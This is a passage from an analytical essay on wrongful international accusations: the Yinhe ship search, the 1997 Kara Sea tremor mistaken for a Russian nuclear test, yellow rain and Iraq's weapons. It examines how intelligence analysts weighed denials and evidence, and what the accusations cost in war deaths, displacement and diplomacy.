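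China's Foreign Ministry demanded a public apology and compensation, and called the American conduct hegemonism. Chinese writers still cite the Yinhe incident as a national humiliation. Many add that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation signal, and give this as one reason China built its own system, BeiDou. This claim is hard to check, but those who believe it conclude that China should not depend on technology the United States controls.

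### The tremor of August 1997

Early on 16 August 1997, seismometers recorded a tremor of magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the previous September. US satellites had observed activity at the test site on 14 and 16 August that looked just like preparations for a nuclear test. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) reports that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright sent Russia a formal protest on 20 August, asserting that an underground nuclear explosion had probably occurred at the site.

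The *Washington Times* made the suspicion public on 28 August. The next day Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said the tremor was an "ordinary" earthquake under the Kara Sea, as reported in the Acronym Institute's *Scare Over Seismic Event in Russia*. Russia also demanded an apology, according to RFE/RL.

The activity on the island also had an innocent explanation. Russia had said it conducted experiments there in which ordinary explosives squeeze plutonium without starting a nuclear chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments, and the United States conducts them in Nevada. The preparations look almost identical to those for a nuclear test, but the explosions are too small for distant seismometers to detect.

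The Russian account therefore required an earthquake to have happened by coincidence on a day when the test site was busy. This made it sound contrived, but such coincidences are not very rare when instruments can detect small tremors. Van der Vink and colleagues point out that four earthquakes occurred at the Nevada test site on the day of an American experiment of the same kind.

### Locating the tremor

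An earthquake or explosion sends out two main kinds of wave through the ground. P waves compress and stretch the rock in the direction they travel, as sound does in air. S waves shake it from side to side and travel at roughly half the speed. Both leave at the same moment, so the further they go, the further the S waves fall behind. A seismologist can measure the delay and calculate the distance, much as people count the seconds between lightning and thunder:

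distance = delay × (P speed × S speed) ÷ (P speed − S speed)

If P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and S waves at 4, each second between their arrivals adds 8 kilometres to the distance from the source. One station gives only a distance, so the source could be anywhere on a circle around that station. Seismologists need other stations to find where on the circle the source was.

One of the stations the United States used to watch Novaya Zemlya was at Lahti, in southern Finland. By chance, Lahti was almost exactly as far from the test site as from the tremor's origin under the Kara Sea. The delay there was nearly the same as for a Soviet nuclear test on 24 October 1990, so analysts inferred that the tremor had come from the test site too. They used only stations in the US monitoring system, and the area where they thought the tremor could have occurred included both the test site and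 the actual origin.

Records from a station at Kevo, in northern Finland, showed that the tremor could not have come from the test site. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared the station's records of the tremor and the 1990 explosion. The delay between P and S waves was about eight seconds longer for the tremor. They put the explosion 1,048 kilometres from Kevo and the tremor 1,127 kilometres away, a difference of 79 kilometres. This is about 10 kilometres for each extra second, slightly more than in the simple example because S waves on this route travel at more than half the speed of P waves.

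The treaty's prototype data centre in Virginia had automatically located the tremor about an hour after it happened, using three stations, and the location was close to the final estimate. The tremor was more than 100 kilometres from the test site, under about 400 metres of water. Seismologists in Norway and Russia confirmed within days that it was in the Kara Sea. A nuclear test there would have required a large drilling operation at sea, and nobody had reported any sign of one.

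### Earthquake or explosion

The tremor's location ruled out a test at Novaya Zemlya but did not prove that it was an earthquake. To test that, seismologists compared the strengths of its P and S waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which makes strong P waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes strong S waves. At Kevo, the tremor's P waves were weak relative to its S waves, as expected from an earthquake, while explosions at the test site had produced the opposite pattern.

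Richards and Kim considered this clear evidence. In *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*, Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997) thought the ratio was inconclusive. Their caution was reasonable, because the ratio may depend on an event's size, and the 1990 explosion was about a hundred times larger than the 1997 event.

They did find a second tremor, of magnitude 2.6, from the same place a little more than four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but Richards and Kim wrote that any aftershock of a small nuclear explosion there would be too weak to detect. Ringdal and colleagues searched two more weeks of records for further aftershocks and found none. They concluded that the location suggested a natural earthquake but that the data did not allow a firm answer.

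The last doubt was about the tremor's depth. The original set of stations could not show it, so an explosion in the water remained possible. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, went back to every record they could find and measured the arrival times again. By 2007 they had concluded that the tremor was most likely an earthquake about 10 to 30 kilometres down, too deep for anyone to have placed a bomb.

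### Open data and the CIA's partial retreat

Much of the best evidence came from outside the treaty's monitoring network. The network's nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of service for repairs that day. The station at Kevo, a short distance away, belonged to a global research network that publishes its data, and it had records of earlier Soviet explosions for comparison. Finland supplied data from its national stations. Records from Amderma, a Russian station south of Novaya Zemlya, arrived weeks later and confirmed that the two tremors came from the same place.

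The open data let scientists outside the US government check the accusation and publish their results, so nobody had to rely on Russia's denial. Van der Vink and colleagues argue that US analysts could have known within hours that the tremor was offshore if they had used all the available data. They blame the mistake more on the decision not to do so than on bad luck.

US agencies were slow to accept the correction. Nilsen (1997) reported that by mid-September a classified Air Force study had found that the tremor was most likely a small earthquake. Later that month, other officials were still calling it "unresolved". The Pentagon had given the director of the prototype data centre permission to present the data at a research meeting on 25 September, but the permission was withdrawn. Spurgeon Keeny warned in *Aftershocks From the Novaya Zemlya Earthquake* that failing to acknowledge an earthquake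 would cast doubt on Russia's good faith and on whether anyone could verify the treaty.

The CIA announced its conclusion on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor. A panel of four outside experts had found that the tremor was "almost certainly not associated with the activities at Novaya Zemlya and was not nuclear". The panel added that nobody could say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) criticised this reluctance to call it an earthquake, since many respected seismologists were by then sure that it was one.

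The panel's caution about the cause was defensible, because Ringdal and colleagues were also unsure. But that uncertainty does not excuse the delay in dropping the US accusation that Russia had conducted a nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists had known since August that the tremor came from somewhere else.

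## Why the true explanations were rejected

The United States took 80 days to accept that the Kara Sea tremor was not a nuclear test, and about six weeks to accept that the Yinhe was not carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. The other three disputes lasted much longer.

| | Yellow rain | Iraq's destroyed weapons | Aluminium tubes | The Yinhe | Kara Sea tremor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what | The United States, that Moscow's allies had used toxins | Iraq, that it had no banned weapons left | Iraq, that the tubes were for rockets | The United States, though in practice China had to open the cargo | The United States, that Russia had tested a weapon |
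| The accused's record | A secret biological weapons programme, not yet exposed | Chemical attacks, hidden weapons, false declarations | A secret centrifuge programme before 1991 | Suspected sales of weapons ingredients to Iran | Nuclear tests at the site until 1990 |
| Access | Refused in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Refused for almost four years, then granted in November 2002 | Granted, with documents and samples | Granted at a Saudi port | Not needed, because seismic records were open |
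| Decisive test | A microscope for the yellow spots, but nothing for every alleged attack | None that was quick | Nearly decisive: a comparison with Iraq's own rocket | A search of the cargo | Locating the tremor |
| Run before the charge? | No | No | Yes, by the Energy Department, but the CIA was not persuaded | No | A good location was available, but US analysts relied on other stations |
| Time to correction | About 20 months to explain the spots; charge never withdrawn | About 20 months from Powell's speech to the Iraq Survey Group's report | More than three years | About six weeks | 80 days |

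Officials rejected the innocent explanation both when the accuser had to prove the charge, as with yellow rain, and when the accused had to disprove it, as in Iraq, so the burden of proof does not explain why they disbelieved the accused.

Both quick corrections also involved a test that could settle the matter and that the accuser could check for itself. The tubes case shows that such evidence is not enough if the accuser discounts it. The United States also had less at stake in one ship or one small tremor than in a war, which may have made backing down easier. Five cases are too few to separate these causes. They also can't show how often disbelief is a mistake, because the accused was telling the truth on the main point in all five.

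### What a denial is worth

Officials had good reason to give the denials little weight. An analyst who is 90 percent sure that a government is guilty puts the odds of guilt at 9 to 1. A denial with the likelihood ratio of 0.98 from the earlier example lowers those odds to 8.82 to 1, which leaves the analyst 89.8 percent sure.

Passing a test that a guilty government would probably fail is far stronger evidence of innocence. Suppose the accused government lets inspectors search a site without warning, and 90 percent of innocent governments would pass such a search but only 10 percent of guilty ones would. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 90, or one ninth, which lowers the odds of guilt to slightly less than even. A second, independent pass reduces the probability of guilt to about 10 percent.

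| Belief in guilt at the start | After a denial | After one passed search | After two passed searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8% | 49% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.0% | 92% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After two passed searches, an analyst who started out 90 percent sure of guilt thinks it is unlikely, while one who started out 99 percent sure still thinks it is more likely than not. An analyst who starts out completely certain cannot learn anything from the searches.

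A clever cheat might also pass the search. If 80 percent of guilty governments could hide the evidence, a denial and a passed search together would lower suspicion of guilt only from 90 percent to about 89 percent. The Yinhe search was hard to cheat because the US Navy had been following the ship and the inspectors knew which two chemicals to look for, while Iraq had far more places to hide evidence.

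### When finding nothing counted as evidence

If a country could be skilled at concealment, a search that finds nothing may be only weak evidence of innocence. But it is still not evidence of guilt, because inspectors will find nothing in an innocent country at least as often as in a guilty one.

According to the WMD Commission, chaired by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, some US analysts started from the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq probably still had hidden weapons, but over time it "hardened into a presumption". They then took contrary information as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things. When satellite images from 2001 contradicted Curveball's description of mobile biological weapons factories, they attributed the mismatch to Iraqi deception. They also called Iraq's true explanation of the tubes a "cover story".

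CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States had no embassy in Iraq and few good sources there, so hardly any evidence could have met that standard.

The Butler review, an official British inquiry of 2004, found similar problems. British analysts had applied a different burden of proof to Iraq's chemical and biological weapons than to its nuclear programme, and had tended to infer that banned programmes existed. They had also overreacted to earlier mistakes, remembering their underestimates of Iraq better than their overestimates. Their worst-case estimates often appeared in later papers without that label, so an accurate Iraqi declaration would seem to fall short.

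By the time inspectors left in March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Britain had given it about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. Inspectors examined nine of those sites and found relevant material at two. One had engines for the Al Samoud 2 missile, and the other had nuclear documents from 1991. The intelligence therefore had some value, but it had not led to any chemical or biological weapons.

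Butler and his colleagues were surprised that nobody formally re-evaluated the intelligence as these results came in. They also found it odd that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for ministers, produced only an initial assessment of Iraq's December declaration, 11 days after Iraq submitted it, and never reassessed the declaration.

US officials drew a similar conclusion in late 1983, when they reported a sharp fall in lethal yellow rain attacks and said that American pressure had made the Soviet Union stop. Meselson told Tucker that the reports would also have declined if they had been mistaken from the start and interviewers had become less credulous. The decline therefore did little to distinguish the two explanations.

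### Whether politics caused the mistakes

The WMD Commission found no case in which political pressure had changed an analytical judgement about Iraq's weapons, though many people blame the error on leaders who wanted a war and pressed analysts to supply the evidence. The commission relied heavily on what the analysts said, and few people would readily admit to bending their conclusions.

A CIA staff survey from April 2004 gives some indirect support to the commission's finding. In the centre that analysed foreign weapons programmes, 17 percent of analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. The figure across the CIA's analytical branch was 23 percent, so the weapons analysts did not report unusual difficulty in publishing dissent.

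A better argument comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011) examines the Iraq error alongside the US failure to see how insecure the Shah of Iran was in 1978. In a letter quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, he pointed out that the White House also pressed the CIA to confirm links between Saddam and terrorism, and the CIA refused. If pressure explained the CIA's assessments, he argued, its assessments of those links should also have moved towards what the administration wanted.

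This comparison serves as a rough control, because the same agency faced pressure from the same White House on both subjects. But pressure may work best on analysts who already lean toward the desired conclusion, as they did on weapons but not on terrorism. Jervis also thought the accusation of political interference had discouraged people from looking for other causes. Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book, quotes him calling the accusation "a barrier to more careful thought".

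Critics found contrary evidence in the commission's own report. Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning Curveball's reliability. That shows pressure to conform inside the agency, though not necessarily from politicians. Thomas Powers, replying to Jervis in The New York Review of Books, noted that Jervis accepted there had been some politicisation late in the process, and wrote, "that is when politicization counts".

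The sequence of documents supports Powers to some extent. In May 2002 the White House asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, before a classified estimate existed for it to summarise. When officials later tried to make the two documents agree, phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the main conclusions. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* goes further and alleges political manipulation of the intelligence.

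The analysts seem to have believed what they wrote, but the desire to make a public case made their conclusions sound more certain. The Butler review similarly found no deliberate distortion in Britain. The later Iraq Inquiry noted that earlier British inquiries had narrower terms of reference than its own.

Historians still disagree about how much Iraq's weapons mattered to the Bush administration. Stieb (2023) describes two schools in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* One, which includes Jervis, thinks the administration sincerely feared the weapons after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The other thinks they were a pretext for a war to extend American power. If the second school is right, better proof from Iraq might not have prevented the invasion. But a pretext in Washington would not explain why few analysts judged Iraq's weapons correctly, even in countries that opposed the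 war.

The evidence of political influence is stronger for yellow rain. Melvin Goodman, a former division chief in the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis, told the Senate in 1991 that Haig had made his charge without evidence and that the agency had then provided much of the misleading intelligence. Goodman exaggerated the lack of evidence, since Haig had one positive sample. But Richard Burt's memoranda about timing and "maximum impact" show that politics determined when the government went public.

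### Accusing first and checking later

In all five cases, the accuser made the charge before settling the decisive question. After a public accusation, officials have more to lose from a negative result, and they may start defending the charge instead of testing it.

Burt told Congress in 1981 that a refugee had spilled a water sample containing yellow rain on himself and arrived in Thailand "gravely ill". He distanced himself from the story only after Meselson pointed out how much T-2 the water would have needed to contain. Tucker also thinks that Haig's speech made the case public too early, because intelligence agencies could not defend it without revealing secrets. Officials ended up asking outside scientists to trust evidence the scientists could not see.

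Britain's government went public about Iraq almost as quickly. Tony Blair commissioned a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 3 September 2002 and published it three weeks later. In March the Joint Intelligence Committee had called its intelligence on those weapons "sporadic and patchy". The dossier left out such warnings, and Blair told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". After the war, Britain's foreign intelligence service still considered only two of its five main human sources fully reliable, and those two had sent the less alarming reports.

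US intelligence agencies wrote their October 2002 estimate in about three weeks, although such estimates normally take several months. In the weeks before the agencies discussed the draft, a committee of nuclear experts tried several times to meet about the tubes but never did. The people who wrote the estimate thought more time would probably not have changed its overall judgements.

Poor communication did at least as much damage as haste. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged between the estimate's release and Powell's speech to the Security Council, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from the speech. The speech also used information from another source whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier.

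### True accounts that sounded false

Analysts can hardly estimate the probability of an innocent explanation they have never heard of. Haig's 1982 report compared the refugees' symptoms with those of trichothecene poisoning and six known chemical weapons. The toxins were the best match, but Meselson and Robinson point out that the report did not compare the symptoms with those of natural illness, smoke inhalation or battle injuries, the most ordinary causes.

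An invented example shows how much the possibility of an unknown cause can weaken evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks yellow spots would appear in 80 percent of cases with a toxin attack and 1 percent of cases without one. The likelihood ratio is 80. Now suppose the analyst, without knowing about bees, allows a one-in-ten chance that some unknown natural process always produces such spots. The spots would then be expected in about 11 percent of cases without an attack, and the ratio would fall to about 7.

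Iraq's claim that it had destroyed its weapons was familiar enough, but Iraq had also destroyed the records that could have supported the claim and had lied about the details. Catching a government in a lie is evidence of guilt, but weaker evidence than it seems. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of guilty governments in a lie, and 60 percent of innocent governments that had something else to hide, each lie they caught would raise the odds of guilt by a factor of only 1.5. Iraq had many other things to hide, including old lies and what had happened to its anthrax.

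China's account of the Yinhe was simple, and neither strange nor mixed with proven lies, but US officials still did not believe it until the ship was searched, so a clear and honest account does not remove the need for a test.

### What the accusers got right

In both main cases, the accused government was capable of what the accusers suspected. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly violated it on a vast scale. Tucker writes that several senior defectors gave accounts of the programme that supported one another. Anyone who assumed in 1981 that Moscow would break the convention was right, although much of the proof came later.

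The Soviet biological weapons programme was a good reason to investigate yellow rain, but it was weaker evidence that yellow rain was a toxin weapon. According to Ken Alibek, who knew much but not all of the Soviet effort, the Soviet Union stopped developing toxins for warfare after 1973 because living microbes such as anthrax could cover a larger area. The KGB kept working on poisons such as ricin for assassinations.

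The case for suspecting Iraq was stronger. In November 1990 US agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but discovered after the Gulf War that it had been much closer to one than almost anyone had expected. Other countries' intelligence services also believed in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons. Even Hans Blix later wrote that his "gut feelings" were that Iraq still had prohibited items and the documents to prove it.

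The WMD Commission accepted this suspicion as reasonable. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons, and the commission thought doubts would have remained even if the United States had recruited one of them. It criticised analysts for never seriously considering that Saddam might have given up his weapons, but thought they would probably have reached the same conclusion if they had.

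Planning for the worst was also right for some purposes. The Butler review called it irresponsible "in the highest degree" to send soldiers into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. Even a 10 percent chance of a gas attack is enough to justify issuing gas masks, though not telling the public that the gas exists. The British assessment that most influenced the dossier, dated 9 September 2002, was meant for military and other contingency planning. The dossier repeated its precautionary judgements without some of their caveats.

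The evidence did not justify certainty. The WMD Commission described how US analysts had built one uncertain judgement on another without carrying over the uncertainty. In the October estimate, they judged that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, based largely on gaps in its accounts and its capacity to make more. Because satellite images seemed to show more activity at ammunition depots, they also concluded that Iraq had made much of this in the past year. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, so some of the apparent increase may have come from taking more pictures. The analysts did not know how much the coverage had increased.

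Such chains weaken quickly. If three judgements each have a 70 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is only 34 percent. One senior analyst told the commission that chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a programme. Curveball's fabricated reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

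In March 2002 some officials advised British ministers that the Security Council would want incontrovertible proof of large-scale Iraqi activity, and that the available intelligence was not robust enough to provide it. But over the next year the British and American governments expressed more certainty in public, even as inspectors failed to find an arsenal.

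## What the wrongful accusations cost

Two of the five accusations, both against Iraq, helped start a war. The other three mostly damaged trust and reputation, which is harder to measure. In all five cases, it is easier to list what followed the accusation than to show that the accusation caused it.

### Yellow rain, nerve gas and arms control

Critics sometimes blame the yellow rain charge for a new generation of American chemical weapons. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, and the Army wanted to replace its ageing stock with binary weapons. These keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until they mix in flight to form a nerve agent. In February 1982, five months after Haig's speech, President Reagan told Congress that production was essential to the national interest. According to Hillmer and Yang, the radio show *Radiolab* said in 2012 that Reagan had used yellow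 rain "as a pretense to order the manufacture of chemical weapons".

Yellow rain gave supporters of binary chemical weapons a vivid example, but they would probably have made much the same case without it. Congress had approved the first money for a binary weapons plant in 1980, before Haig's speech, and the main argument for the weapons was the Soviet stockpile, which was real. The timing also suggests that the accusation wasn't what persuaded Congress, which refused to pay for production in 1982, 1983 and 1984, when the accusation was fresh, and agreed in 1985, after the bee explanation had badly damaged it.

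The damage to arms control talks also seems small. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on medium-range missiles two months after Haig's speech. The Soviets walked out in November 1983 because of new American missiles in Europe, not because of yellow rain. The two governments still signed a missile treaty in 1987, and most of the world signed a ban on chemical weapons in 1993.

Governments still believed some later charges of chemical weapons use after yellow rain. In March 1984 a UN team went to Iran, tested samples and confirmed that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had injured Iranian soldiers. Few governments disputed the finding. Their response was weak more because they did not want Iran to win its war against Iraq than because they doubted the evidence.

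The yellow rain charge may have made a true accusation less credible. The Reagan administration's reports to Congress listed yellow rain and a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk as violations of the same convention. Anyone who learned that the yellow rain charge rested largely on bee droppings had a reason to doubt the anthrax charge, which was correct.

### The Hmong and the *Radiolab* interview

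Neither side of the scientific dispute denies that the Hmong lost relatives, homes and a country. Meselson told the Future of Life Institute that he was sure they had been shot at and bombed with napalm. But the US government had publicized Hmong deaths mainly as evidence against Moscow, and when that evidence failed, people began to treat the deaths as part of a discredited story.

The *Radiolab* episode of September 2012 shows how this could happen. The hosts, Robert Krulwich and Jad Abumrad, interviewed Eng Yang, a Hmong man who described himself as a survivor of yellow rain. His niece, the memoirist Kao Kalia Yang, interpreted. After he had told some of his story, the hosts asked whether he was sure yellow rain had been a chemical weapon. Krulwich said that Eng Yang had not seen the pollen fall or seen a plane, and added, "All of this is hearsay." Kao Kalia Yang answered in distress that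 her uncle had agreed to talk because he thought somebody was at last interested in the Hmong who had died. In the discussion after the interview, Krulwich suggested that she was trying to "monopolize the story".

Many listeners were furious, though a minority defended the show. Krulwich apologised for his tone, and *Radiolab* edited the recording but kept its conclusion about the bees. Hillmer and Yang add that the broadcast did not translate Eng Yang's remark that the Hmong harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like. An executive at the station replied that other evidence contradicted him. Hmong in Thailand had indeed failed to recognise the droppings, but the show could have aired both. Hillmer regrets having put the producer in touch with Kao Kalia Yang, and he asks readers to treat his account sceptically.

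Some of the comments that Hillmer and Yang collected show that the interview blurred two separate questions: whether the yellow spots were poison and whether Eng Yang's neighbours died. One listener wrote that terrible suffering did not give the Hmong "the right to paint over potential historical inaccuracy". The hosts could have told Eng Yang that the questions were separate before asking about bees.

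It is unclear how much of this harm comes from the accusation. Washington tied the deaths to the toxin claim, but the journalists chose how to question a bereaved man thirty years later. Many Hmong still believe that aircraft gassed them, and for them the injury is that people stopped believing the charge, not that Haig made it.

### Counting the dead in Iraq

About 4,500 American and 179 British service members died in the Iraq War. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

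One way to count deaths is to record them individually. Iraq Body Count's *The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq* lists civilians killed by violence, using mostly media reports, supplemented by records from hospitals, morgues and other organisations. It misses deaths that nobody reported.

The other method is a household survey. Interviewers visit groups of homes, called clusters, and ask who has died. Researchers then scale up the answers to the whole population. Small samples make this risky. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) gives an example from a 2006 survey led by Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University. In one cluster, families reported 24 deaths from a month that the survey was not supposed to cover, which added about 50,000 to the national estimate.

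A survey can also measure excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected at the pre-war death rate. These include people who died because hospitals or water supplies failed. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 2,000 households and estimated about 405,000 excess deaths. The researchers thought they had missed at least 55,000 more among families who had left the country. *The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll* (Rawaf, 2013) takes its figure of "close to half a million" from this study.

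| Source | What it measures | Period | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Living Conditions Survey (21,668 households) | War-related deaths | March 2003 to May 2004 | 24,000 | 18,000 to 29,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey (9,345 households) | Violent deaths | March 2003 to June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000 to 223,000 |
| Burnham's survey (1,849 households), recalculated by Spagat | Violent deaths | March 2003 to mid-2006 | 670,000 | 440,000 to 940,000 |
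| Hagopian and colleagues (2,000 households) | Excess deaths from all causes | March 2003 to June 2011 | 405,000 | 48,000 to 751,000 |
| Iraq Body Count | Recorded violent deaths of civilians | March 2003 onwards | – | 187,499 to 211,046 |
| Iraq Body Count, with combatants | Violent deaths | March 2003 onwards | 300,000 | – |

Burnham's survey and the Family Health Survey cover almost the same months, but the bottom of Burnham's range is nearly twice the top of the Family Health Survey's, so at least one must be badly wrong. Spagat rejects Burnham's, citing evidence of fabricated data and a formal censure by the American Association for Public Opinion Research for refusing to disclose the survey's methods. He also rejects a 2004 survey whose interviewers kept close to a few main roads, and a polling company's estimate of about a million deaths. The Family Health Survey has a weakness too,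 because it roughly doubled its raw figure to allow for unreported deaths and areas too dangerous to visit.

Without the flawed surveys, the remaining sources give fairly similar figures for violent deaths, and Iraq Body Count's total including combatants falls in the middle of them. About 300,000 violent deaths is therefore the best current figure. The number of excess deaths is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 48,000 to 751,000.

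### Displacement and money

In 2008 the UN refugee agency estimated that more than 4.7 million Iraqis had left their homes, many of them before 2003. Most of the people still displaced today fled a later war. The International Organization for Migration has used local informants across the country to count displaced Iraqis since 2014, when the Islamic State group seized much of the north and west. Its *Iraq Master List Report 135* (2026) lists 997,334 people still displaced inside Iraq at the end of 2025 and 4.95 million who had returned. More than half of those still displaced came from Ninewa, the province around Mosul. Some recent displacement has little to do with war. Most of the 1,512 people who went home and had to leave again in 2025 came from districts suffering from drought.

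The Congressional Research Service put direct US spending on the Iraq War at about $815 billion up to 2014. Brown University's Costs of War project gave a higher figure, $1.8 trillion by 2023 for Iraq and Syria together, because it also counted veterans' care and interest on government borrowing. Adding future veterans' care up to 2050 brought its total to $2.9 trillion. Britain's Iraq Inquiry put the direct British cost at £9.2 billion at least. None of these sums includes the damage to Iraq.

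### Would the war have happened anyway?

The wrongful accusation caused these costs only if disbelief of Iraq's account led to the invasion. Stieb describes two schools of thought on why the invasion happened. The security school holds that officials sincerely feared the weapons, while the hegemony school holds that the weapons were a pretext.

Melvyn Leffler, the leading historian of the security school, argues that after September 2001 the Bush administration would no longer tolerate the risk of Iraq passing weapons to terrorists. Ahsan Butt, of the hegemony school, calls the invasion a "performative war", meant to show the world what happened to states that defied the United States. Others in this school stress the hope of spreading democracy in the Middle East.

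Each school has trouble with a question that the other answers easily. The school that says the United States invaded because of weapons and terrorism struggles to explain why it chose Iraq, when North Korea had a more advanced weapons programme and Iran gave terrorists more support. The school that says the United States had wanted dominance all along struggles to explain why it did not invade in 1998, when the inspectors left. Stieb suggests that hegemony may explain why the United States chose Iraq, and security may explain why it invaded when it did.

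Whether better proof could have prevented the war depends on when Bush decided to invade, and scholars disagree about that. Leffler says he decided in January 2003, after Iraq had failed to satisfy the new inspections. If so, convincing evidence in December 2002 might have prevented the war. Michael Mazarr thinks the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by the end of 2001. Stieb largely agrees with Mazarr, and argues that Washington set the standard for successful inspections so high that failure was almost certain. If they are right, 16 boxes of honest records would have had little effect on the White House's decision.

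New documents may not settle this. In October 2001 Blair wrote to Bush that they needed to deal with Saddam and could work out a strategy later. Butt reads the letter as agreement on regime change, while Leffler reads the same correspondence as evidence that neither man was rushing to war. Leffler also relies on interviews with former officials, who have an obvious interest in saying they tried to avoid war. Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* puts more weight on two decades in which Washington and Baghdad misread each other, which makes the disbelief of 2002 look like a late stage of a long hostility.

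Even if the hegemony school is right about motives, the weapons claim still mattered. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary and a strong advocate of invasion, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. Bush's adviser Karl Rove later doubted that the war would have happened without the claim, because he thought Congress would probably not have authorised it. The British government's legal case depended entirely on Iraq's failure to disarm. Bush said in 2005 that he would still have invaded if he had known what he had since learned, but he was defending the war by then.

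So disbelief was probably necessary for the war that took place, and almost certainly for Britain's part in it. It was not enough to cause the war, since France and Germany also suspected Iraq but opposed the invasion. The death toll also depended on later decisions, such as disbanding the Iraqi army, and on the people who did the killing. Without an invasion, Iraqis would have gone on living under Saddam and sanctions, which also harmed them.

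### Whether disarming pays

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 and remained under sanctions for another 12 years. Disbelief was only one reason the sanctions lasted. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and in 1998 Congress made Saddam's removal official U.S. policy. An Iraqi official could reasonably conclude that even perfect proof of disarmament would not end the sanctions.

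North Korea's foreign ministry said in April 2003 that the Iraq War showed the need for a powerful deterrent, and in 2016 the country's state news agency cited the fates of Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi to justify a nuclear test. These statements are weak evidence that the war changed North Korean policy, because the country had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two months before the invasion and had a strong reason to present its bomb as self-defence.

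Libya, by contrast, agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical programmes in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, and the United States and Britain improved relations with it in return. Then in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. For a government deciding whether to disarm, that may be a more discouraging example than Iraq, and it had nothing to do with a wrongful accusation. China's distrust after the Yinhe search is easier to trace to the accusation.

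### The British vote on Syria

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, and lost by 285 votes to 272.

Cameron told MPs that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" the well of public opinion. He also admitted that nobody could be 100 percent certain who was responsible for the attack in Syria, which was more candid than Blair had been in 2002. But this time the warning was right. UN inspectors reported clear and convincing evidence on 16 September that rockets carrying sarin had been used, and later investigations supported the view that Syrian forces had fired them.

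But the vote doesn't show that most MPs disbelieved the charge. The opposition Labour Party had proposed its own motion, which asked for compelling evidence and a report from the UN inspectors but left military action possible. It also lost, with 220 votes in favour, but most MPs had voted for one motion or the other. Many opponents accepted that Syria had used sarin but doubted that a few days of bombing would help. Iraq hadn't made MPs reject force altogether either, since a year later they voted by 524 to 43 for air strikes against Islamic State.

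It is also unclear whether the vote did any harm. It encouraged President Obama to consult Congress before acting, and during the delay Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Inspectors supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes. Syria secretly kept some, and used sarin again in 2017. Air strikes in 2013 might have deterred that attack, but they could hardly have destroyed as much of the stockpile.

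### Sverdlovsk

A government that accepts every innocent explanation makes the opposite mistake. In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, where the Soviet military had a biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, which was believable because people can catch anthrax by eating infected animals.

Meselson joined a CIA working group on the outbreak. He told the Future of Life Institute that the main difficulty was the timing. Textbooks said that people who inhaled anthrax fell ill within about a week, but these victims had died over six weeks, and a cloud from the laboratory would have passed in hours. The disease can in fact take much longer to appear. Not knowing this made a true charge look doubtful, much as not knowing enough about bees had made a false one look true.

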